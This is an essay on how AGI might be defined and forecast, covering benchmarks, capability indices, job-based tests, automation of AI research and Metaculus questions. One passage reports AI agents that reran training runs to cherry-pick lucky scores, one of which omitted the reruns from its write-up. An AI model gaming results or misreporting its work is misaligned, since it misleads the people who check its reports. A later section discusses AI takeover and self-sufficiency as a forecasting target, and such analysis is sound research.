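Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. Controlling for size did lower the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, but 0.48 is still substantial. Kearns's preferred analysis, which controls for size and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, splits the dominant factor into two of similar strength. But the same split appeared when Kearns assumed the S-shaped relationship without controlling for size, so size can't explain the split.

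Benchmarks can also overlap in content. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor, plus an extra link between a mathematics benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark that includes mathematics questions. But overlap within a subject can't explain all of the correlation between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, compared with 0.79 for those in the same category, such as coding.

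Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

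A battery of tasks would be far more informative in the deep world, where success at the tested tasks would carry over to the rest, than in the contingent world, where success would mainly show which tasks the developers had worked on.

Epoch AI took Claude's profile of abilities as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and other work for AI agents, and at the time Claude was good at those but not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

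### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the general factor into a single number. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at each level of ability. It then assigns each model the ability level that best matches its results. Epoch can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, such as an old model that failed most of the hard ones and a new model that gets near-perfect scores on the easy ones.

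Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time.

The index is useful for seeing whether progress is speeding up, but no score on it marks the arrival of AGI. The scale has no maximum, and its units depend on the statistical model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI describes its own method as "just an early attempt".

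A forecaster also can't add people to the scale and wait for AI to overtake them, because no single number can rank people and models correctly on every kind of test. Most people solve abstract puzzles that many models fail, while many models answer science questions that most people can't. On one set of PhD-level science questions, skilled people from outside the field score 22%, slightly worse than guessing, and the best model scores about 95%.

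The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab therefore used four scales in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). In late August 2026, it estimated that the best models had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge but probably only the average person on abstract puzzles. The estimates are shaky because 94% of the possible scores were missing, and four of the ten statistical runs placed the human groups differently.

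### Abilities that no factor can detect

A general factor can reflect only abilities that vary between the models in the sample. The ADeLe Team, who are developing another way to measure AI abilities, point out that factor analysis misses any ability that nearly all models have or nearly all lack. If no model can remember last week's conversations, they all score zero on a test of it. Those scores can't correlate with scores on any other test, so the general factor won't show that the ability is missing.

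The problem is worse for models than for people because models change quickly. The structure of human abilities stays stable for decades, so a psychologist can use last year's results to interpret this year's. Factors found among models with similar designs and training text may not apply to the next generation or to a system built differently, such as the small model in the previous section trained only on ARC puzzles.

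Kearns tested how well models' scores on some tasks predict their scores on another. For each of the 19 tasks, he estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 and used those estimates to predict how the best fifth of models would do on that task. The predictions were much more accurate for some tasks than others. The average squared error was about 70 times as large for working out when someone could have been somewhere as for answering questions about a table of penguins.

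All 19 tasks were multiple-choice, and the method could also use the weaker models' scores on the missing task. Predicting performance on a months-long job from a set of exams should be harder.

The ADeLe Team instead define 18 abilities in advance and rate how much of each a question demands. They then compare these ratings with a model's ability profile to predict whether it will answer correctly. When given two questions from unfamiliar tasks, one that a model had answered correctly and one that it had answered incorrectly, the method rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 73–85% of the time, depending on the model. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The method is useful for predicting ordinary performance, but not accurate enough to show that a system has no important gaps.

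### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, also starts from a list of abilities. It defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing people's scores on many kinds of test. The theory places g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrower skills at the bottom.

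Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten abilities a weight of 10%.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
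| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the novel draft a user shared yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and don't make up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3% | 3% |
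| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 was weakest at storing new memories and second weakest on speed. It could quickly come up with ideas from what it knew, but it got no credit for accuracy because it often invented facts. The project's website gives scores for only these two models, so the much stronger models released since have no official score.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system's strength in one area can mask a weakness in another. For example, a model that can't store memories may be able to reread a long record of everything a user has told it. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last weeks. A workaround that never failed would be harder to dismiss, since people also rely on written records such as diaries.

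They also admit that other weights would be reasonable. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics get 20% each and the other seven abilities share the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5's score rises to 74%. If memory storage gets 40% and the other abilities share the rest equally, it falls to 38%. A forecaster who extrapolates from 27% and 57% to guess when AI will reach 100% therefore relies partly on an arbitrary choice of weights. The weights don't matter at 100%, because a system with full marks for every ability gets that score under any weighting.

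### Would 100% be enough?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a score of 100% on their battery "signifies AGI", so a full score is sufficient for AGI under their own definition. Whether it would show anything more depends on what a system with that score could do outside the battery.

There is good reason to think a system that passed the whole battery could do a lot. The battery includes reasoning about unfamiliar problems and retaining new information, so the system might be able to learn what it didn't already know. Hendrycks and colleagues also define the tasks broadly rather than as a fixed set of questions. Examiners can therefore rephrase questions and use better tests as they become available, which makes it harder to pass by memorizing answers.

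In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that a score of 100% still wouldn't be enough, because some important abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. Judging by the battery's tests, these might include long-term planning and learning a trade. Planning counts for only 1% of the score, and the example is a travel problem that a person can solve in one sitting. Remembering yesterday's shopping list requires much less learning than a trade does. A system could pass a short test of every ability involved in a long plan or a trade and still fail at the work itself.

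We can also learn more from a short test about a person than about a model. Psychologists chose these tests because they predict other things about people. Kearns argues that researchers can't simply apply a theory of human abilities to language models, because people and models are different kinds of system. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. An adult who could do calculus but never remember the previous day would have a rare and serious medical condition.

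A score of 100% isn't clearly necessary for general intelligence either. Someone born deaf would lose most of the marks for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. A system that can do nearly all cognitive work through text and pictures may likewise have general intelligence despite a low auditory score. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately leave specialist know-how out of their score, and say that the score doesn't directly predict automation. So a system could score 100% and still not count as AGI under an economic definition.

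### Is today's breadth already enough?

Some researchers think AI is already broad enough to count as AGI. In 2023, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, an early computer that was much worse than later ones but already had the key property of generality. GPT-4, one of the best models that year, scores 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery.

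Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more detailed case in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Erika Johnson's account for their university, they argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, a humanlike way of thinking or mastery of every task, since no person can do everything either. They describe three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, the second includes olympiad medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think that current models have reached the first two levels and that few people reach the third.

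Chen and colleagues accept that no single test is decisive. They argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and should judge AI the same way. They write that we credit people with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that high scores, even across many tasks, are not enough evidence of general intelligence. They say the term originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, whereas benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions. They also say current models lack lasting goals, struggle with long projects and need people to set up and correct their work.

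Todd agrees that AGI hasn't arrived, but is less dismissive of what models can do. In early 2026, he wrote that they were superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost everyone at others, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, dealing with someone who is trying to cheat them, or learning from more than about a week of experience. Another of his examples was Pokémon, which a later OpenAI model has finished.

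### Facts, definitions and inferences

The three sides agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. They all accept that models score very well on difficult tests, and Chen and colleagues accept that models don't set their own goals. The sides disagree about how well models cope with unfamiliar situations, which further testing could help to settle.

Some of the evidence Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer is weak. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but a capable system could have little economic effect if businesses were slow to adopt it. They also dismiss AI's early proofs of open mathematical problems as recombinations of known techniques, but human mathematicians often make progress that way too.

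Todd's disagreement with Chen and colleagues is mostly about how to define general intelligence. Todd compares AI with people who are skilled at each task, because employers don't hire people at random, which means measuring AI against a different expert on every task. Chen and colleagues ask whether AI is as general as an individual person, who can be very bad at most tasks.

*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from general intelligence to AGI. Daniel Story makes a similar complaint in the comments at Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But when critics point out that models have no bodies, they say that requiring tasks that involve movement is a human-centred bias. Story replies that their starting definition was itself based on humans. The objection seems fair,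 although many definitions of AGI avoid the problem by excluding physical tasks.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the same article, also questions whether we can infer intelligence from performance. He argues that a huge look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. When we judge another person to be intelligent, we also know that they have a human brain and probably work much as we do. Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is enough in an ordinary shop but not if you know that someone has been making convincing fakes.

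Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the same point with pigeons, which can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including ones they have never seen. We don't conclude from this that pigeons understand photographs as we do.

Forecasters who define AGI by ability can set aside whether a model is "really" intelligent, but they still need to know which other tasks it can do. The sceptics are right that an olympiad medal is weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a teenager. We know which abilities tend to go together in people, but GPT-5's profile shows that a model can have some of them without the others. So it isn't necessarily a bias to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person.

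The dispute suggests that even if forecasters name a set of tasks in advance as sufficient for AGI, people may still disagree about whether a system that can do them all is AGI. A forecaster in 2015 might well have chosen fluent conversation, olympiad-level mathematics and PhD-level science, and expected everyone to recognise AGI once one system could do all three. Models can now do all three, and informed people still disagree about whether they are AGI.

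Forecasters could narrow the disagreement by also predicting how a successful system will do at tasks outside the battery. For example, two forecasters could agree that once a system passes, an examiner will draw ten jobs, each lasting a month, at random from a long list. One might expect the system to succeed at nine and the other at three, and the result would show whose inference from the battery was better. The result wouldn't settle which definition to use. Someone who shares the view of Chen and colleagues could correctly predict three successes and still call the system an AGI, because few people could do more than three of the ten jobs either.

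## Would doing people's jobs, or AI research itself, be enough?

The two forecasters in that example settled their disagreement by giving the system real jobs. Several people have proposed skipping the battery and testing AI on ordinary work and daily life.

### Coffee, college and employment

*What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the AI safety research group MIRI, describes three such tests in roughly increasing order of difficulty. To pass the coffee test, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build a robot that could do this, and others turned his prediction into a test. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed counting a robot as an AGI once it had enrolled at a university, taken classes as people do and earned its degree. The hardest is the employment test, which Nils Nilsson,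 one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005. To pass it, machines must be able to do the jobs that people do for pay.

Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is hard for a robot for the reasons Moravec gave. But a robot might learn to do it by practising in a million simulated kitchens and still be unable to fold a shirt, so being able to make the coffee isn't sufficient for AGI. It isn't necessary either if AGI covers only cognitive tasks, since people who can't use their hands are no less intelligent.

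Universities design degrees for people, so they don't check for many abilities that people already have, such as remembering what happened last week. Goertzel's condition that the robot attend classes like everyone else partly makes up for this, because the robot would have to follow a course for several years, meet deadlines and work with other students. But students choose their subject, and a robot with a degree in mathematics might be very bad at nursing.

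In the employment test, the machine can't choose which jobs to do. In his lecture slides, Nilsson illustrated the test with jobs including meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. A system that could do every job could do nearly everything people do for money, so passing is sufficient for AGI almost by definition. In some surveys, AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation, which is much the same test. But thousands of separate programs, each built for a single job, could automate all work without any of them being general. Nilsson preferred systems that people could teach to do any job, which would rule out this case.

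The test is of little use as an early sign because a system passes only once it can do every job on the list. Nilsson suggested tracking the fraction of jobs that machines can do, which changes before then. But a forecaster can't tell from the fraction alone how soon AI will be able to do the remaining jobs. Suppose AI can do 300 out of 1,000 jobs. If the other 700 all require learning from months of experience, and AI can't do that, the fraction will stay at 30% however much AI improves at everything else, then may jump to 100% soon after somebody solves that one problem. If each of the 700 needs a different missing ability, reaching 100% could take decades.

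### A sample of paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on a sample of professional work. Its 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork, include architecture, game development, animation and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29 hours.

An AI agent gets the same written brief and files as the professional. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

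The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Mazeika and colleagues score agents on 230 secret projects, so the number of successes rose from about six to 95 in thirteen months. The next-best models in Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both scored about 21%.

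A score of 41.3% would be extraordinary for a single worker, because the index compares one system with a different specialist on each project, and hardly anyone can produce acceptable architectural drawings, animated films and sales dashboards. Even a skilled animator who did only the animation projects would probably score below 100%, because some of the results would be worse than the original freelancer's.

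Even so, a score of 100% would leave a lot untested. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that involves dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also left out work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming. And they made sure the brief and files contained everything the worker needed. Employees rarely start with everything they need. They have to find out what the client really wants, notice that the brief contains a mistake, or persuade a colleague in another department to hand over the data. Each project also stands alone, so a system could score 100% without remembering anything from one project to the next.

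Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tried to capture more of this by testing AI on their own organisation's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context themselves. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, answer "not yet" to the question of whether any of the six models could automate the 11 tasks. A model can meet 65% of the criteria but do less than 65% of the job. For example, an article could satisfy nine criteria out of ten and still be unpublishable because it contains an invented statistic.

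### The job that might lead to all the others

Nilsson's test treats all jobs alike, but AI research may be special, because a system that could do it could build general systems without needing to be general itself. The mathematician I. J. Good made a related argument in 1965, but he started with a machine that already surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. The current version starts with a system that may be good at little besides AI research.

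The argument has three steps. AI takes over the work of AI researchers. Research then moves faster than people could have made it move. The faster research soon produces the abilities that AI still lacks, such as learning a trade or managing a difficult client. If all three steps hold, automating AI research is enough to lead to AGI.

This claim is about what the system would cause, whereas the capability claim is about what it can do. On the day AI takes over research, it might still be unable to do a receptionist's job. In that case, anyone who announced that day that AGI had arrived would be wrong, even if it did arrive two years later. The argument also needs all three of its steps to hold. A forecaster who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 51% chance.

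*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) works through the steps month by month for a fictional company. It describes four milestones and estimates how much each would speed up the search for better AI algorithms.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 times |
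| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, on the same terms | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human at each | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

Only the last milestone mentions anything outside AI research, so a system could meet the definitions of the first three and still be no use at running a school. Someone who gives a date for a superhuman coder therefore hasn't given a date for AGI. In the scenario, nine months pass between the superhuman coder and AI that is better than people at everything, but a reader who accepts the first date and doubts the speed-ups could estimate the gap at ten years.

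The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, scored the scenario's predictions up to the end of 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario came out in April 2025 and predicted a superhuman coder 23 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months, until early 2028. The prediction of how much AI would speed up research was particularly inaccurate. The forecasters said their starting estimate had been too high because they made it before METR found that AI tools had slowed some experienced programmers down.

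### Can AI do the research?

AI can do much of the engineering. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that most people he meets at the leading companies now program entirely through AI systems, and he concludes in *Import AI 455* (2026) that AI can already automate a major part of AI research and development. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports Anthropic's statement that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its work.

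That last figure is hard to interpret. If a team makes 1,000 such decisions a year and people make 50 of them, the 50 could include which model to build and which line of research to abandon. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research as a whole by giving AI agents the central questions of two then-unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would conference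 submissions. They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faults on rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the study's 11 coauthors had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. Their judgement was weaker. They thought of much the same hypotheses that the human researchers had started with, then dropped the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction, and they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

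Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approaches. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower test by Epoch AI. Human researchers had recently published a training method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Two AI agents that had never seen this method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent one that was as good. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time.

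On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and counting only the parts that followed the rules, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Owen and Bye write that Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, and Epoch AI's full report on the test puts its improvement at 2% of the human method's.

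This task had a numerical score, so the difficulty of marking research can't fully explain the results. But each score took a lot of computation to obtain, so an agent with 3,000 processor-hours could make far fewer attempts than one searching for a proof. The score was also noisy, so a good result might have been luck.

Both agents exploited luck by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Keeping the best of several runs inflates any noisy score. If a useless method's results vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat its true level by about 1.5 points on average. A company that automated its research with agents like these would need people to check every result, which would use up much of the time it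 had saved.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the human paper in their training data. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but neither matched the original, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty. However, models improve so quickly that results for GPT-5.6 Sol are already a poor guide to the best systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon of AI systems on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

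Sceptics doubt that developers could train AI for research judgement, because nobody can automatically score whether a hypothesis was worth pursuing. One reply is that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could reward agents for work that the reviewers rate highly. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers raised many of the same faults as the human graders, and never accepted a paper in the agents' own reviews. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The experiment therefore can't show whether these reviewers can tell good research from bad.

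Another reply is that AI companies may not need much judgement of this kind. Plenty of their work consists of improving a known score, such as the speed of a training run, and agents do this well. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents to speed up the training of a small language model. Kirgis and colleagues cite the company's experiments as a case of agents beating the human record, although no agent produced a fundamentally new method and the changes that worked resembled published ones. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how far companies could get on work like this alone.

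It would also help to agree on when AI has taken over research. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter about the future of AI, Ajeya Cotra proposes a milestone called parity, which AI reaches when the leading AI company would be better off firing all its human technical staff than giving up its AI agents. This is more precise than asking whether research is "mostly automated", but a company could reach parity and still be unable to do research without people, as long as losing its agents would be even worse.

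### Does automation make research faster?

If AI does much of the engineering, progress might already be speeding up. Google checked for this in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were being automated, but people were still involved.

The figures in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) show how both can be true. AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

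In late November, though, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. He credited it with better models and a faster launch schedule, but didn't claim that the process runs by itself (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

The two accounts can be reconciled. Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, each with a different balance between speed and depth, and a company can release models more often without their abilities growing any faster. AI may also have kept progress on its usual trend when it would otherwise have slowed. AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though the trend showed no acceleration. Still, Google's report is better evidence because it compared progress with an earlier trend, while Kavukcuoglu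 was giving an interview about his own company's success.

Neither could show an acceleration that had just begun. METR (2026) points out that faster progress becomes visible only once a finished model has the new abilities. Even then, someone has to work out how much of the progress came from human researchers and extra computing power. Clear proof of the second step will therefore reach forecasters late.

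Amdahl's law is another reason to expect a small effect at first. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies this law, under which the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose coding takes half the time of a research project. If AI makes the coding 100 times faster, the project goes only about twice as fast. If coding takes 90% of the time, the project goes about nine times as fast. *AI 2027* expects a superhuman AI researcher to make research go 25 times as fast, which is possible only if the parts that AI can't speed up take at most 4% of the original time.

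Experiments may well be limited by chips, even if AI can do the researchers' work. Suppose a company has enough chips for 20 large training experiments a month. It can run only 20, whether 500 human researchers or 500,000 AI ones suggest them. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, try ideas on small models first and write code that uses fewer chips, which might let the company run 40 instead of 20. But methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, and AI companies already keep most of their chips busy.

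*AI 2027* partly accounts for limited computing power. In its scenario, 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only four or five. Limited computing power is therefore a weak reason to doubt that automation would speed up research at all, but a better reason to doubt the scenario's later speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 times, because the stock of chips can't grow nearly as fast as the number of ideas.

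### Would the missing abilities follow?

Even very fast research might not lead to AGI soon if it pursued the wrong methods. Tsvi thinks current methods lack something important. If that is right, automated researchers might spend years perfecting methods that can't produce AGI. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes Claude as able to handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach, which leaves the shifts themselves to people.

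One answer is that AGI may not need a major shift. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes AI research as largely improving complex software, designing and running experiments, and building tools, much of which comes down to software engineering. But the essay assumes this without trying to prove it. A stronger answer is that AI has begun to have new ideas, such as the completely new construction that Moshkovitz saw in OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Someone who thinks AI can never supply a missing idea now has to explain why it could do so in mathematics. The explanation may be that a computer can check a proof, whereas a new approach to AI might do worse than the old one for years before it did better.

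Some abilities also take time to learn because the events an AI must learn from are slow. An AI that manages patients' recovery from surgery needs to know how recoveries go, and a recovery takes months. Better learning methods would reduce the number of cases the AI had to see, but neither they nor faster research would make patients heal sooner. This delay matters little if AGI is defined by learning efficiency, but more if it is defined by being able to do the work now.

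The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index came largely in design, video and other work outside software, so progress spreads beyond what AI companies use in their own research. Cotra's forecasts suggest that it spreads unevenly. In August she checked ten predictions she had made in January about what AI would do that year. AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics and somewhat ahead in games, but only about on schedule in event planning. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests by itself, including finding a venue, corresponding with caterers and photographers, and keeping track of who was coming. Cotra noted that she had picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

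If a company automated its AI research, a forecaster would have good reason to expect AGI sooner. How much sooner would depend on whether the abilities still missing are like those needed for mathematics or those needed for weddings.

### AI that could survive without people

Cotra has also proposed forecasting when there will be a self-sufficient population of AIs (Planned Obsolescence, January 2026). This target doesn't mention research, jobs or general intelligence. The population includes the AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on. It would be self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had died.

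At first, they would have to keep the electricity on and repair the buildings, the chips and the robots doing the repairs. They could run some extra copies by making their software more efficient, but would eventually need more hardware. That might mean mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips and building new data centres and power stations. Later, as materials ran short, they would have to find new ones, which would take new science.

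Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects many people who say AGI is already here to find this absurd, which she considers an advantage of the target. Two people who agree that AI will soon do "virtually all cognitive tasks" can be imagining very different worlds, but they are less likely to misunderstand each other about whether machines could run a chip factory after everyone had died.

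The target suits Cotra's main concern, whether AI could take over the world, because AIs that killed everyone before they could look after themselves would soon shut down. But self-sufficient AI could exist without AGI, or AGI without self-sufficiency. A system could do every cognitive task that people can while humans still ran the power stations, and this might continue for years. Cotra accepts that her target depends on what people build as well as on what AI can do. She doubts the gap would last more than a couple of years, because companies would rush to automate their supply chains.

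Surviving without help does not strictly require general intelligence either, since bacteria do it. AIs would need far greater abilities only because they run on chips, and making chips takes a large part of modern industry. A collection of specialised systems might still manage this together without any one of them being general, and none would need to comfort a patient or teach a child to read. A population of AIs that could keep discovering new science could probably learn those things too, but the definition does not guarantee it.

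Nobody can run the test, because it would require every human to die. Cotra expects a confusing period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace. Observers could instead check whether individual parts of the system, such as a quartz mine, a power station and a chip factory, can each run for a year without staff. These are necessary tasks that anyone can name today, and failing at one would show that AI still depended on people. Even if AI passed all three, it might still fail when the factory needed a spare part that only a human-run company knew how to make.

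## What do published AGI forecasts actually predict?

A forecast of when AGI will arrive needs an endpoint, which is a description of the event clear enough for people to tell later whether it has happened. Some forecasts don't have one. The investor Nathan Benaich ends the list of predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", without defining it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), asks how anyone could grade it. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions for him to check. He counted 2 of the previous year's 10 predictions as correct, 5 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, and he judged those with several conditions by all of them, not just the easiest.

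Forecasters who do specify conditions have to guess which abilities are enough, and changing that guess can move the date by itself. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave new dates for an "Automated Coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because AI seemed to be improving faster and partly because he now thought the AI wouldn't need to be as good. He had thought it would have to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person three years, but he lowered this to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as he estimates, it triples in a little over six months, so on a steady trend the lower requirement alone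 brings the date forward by about half a year.

Some forecasts also have names that don't match what they predict. On the prediction site Manifold, a clock counts down to the date given by a market called *AGI When?*, but the market settles when an AI system passes one demanding Turing test. The clock is therefore an AGI forecast only for people who think passing that test is sufficient for AGI.

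### Metaculus's two questions

Two questions on Metaculus, each with at least 1,800 forecasters, are among the best-known public forecasts of AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020) sets four conditions for a "weakly general" system. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Barnett, 2020) sets four harder conditions.

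| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects |
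| Technical skill | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, reading images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

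Each list rests on the guess that one system able to do four such different things would have to be fairly general, even if building a model car doesn't itself take general intelligence. Both questions therefore require a single "unified" system. The explanation, which Matuschak quotes, rules out a system "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the tasks. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress while it builds the car.

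### Why the weak question stayed open

By early 2026, different AI systems had together met most of the conditions on the weaker list. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick considered three of the four conditions met. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game.

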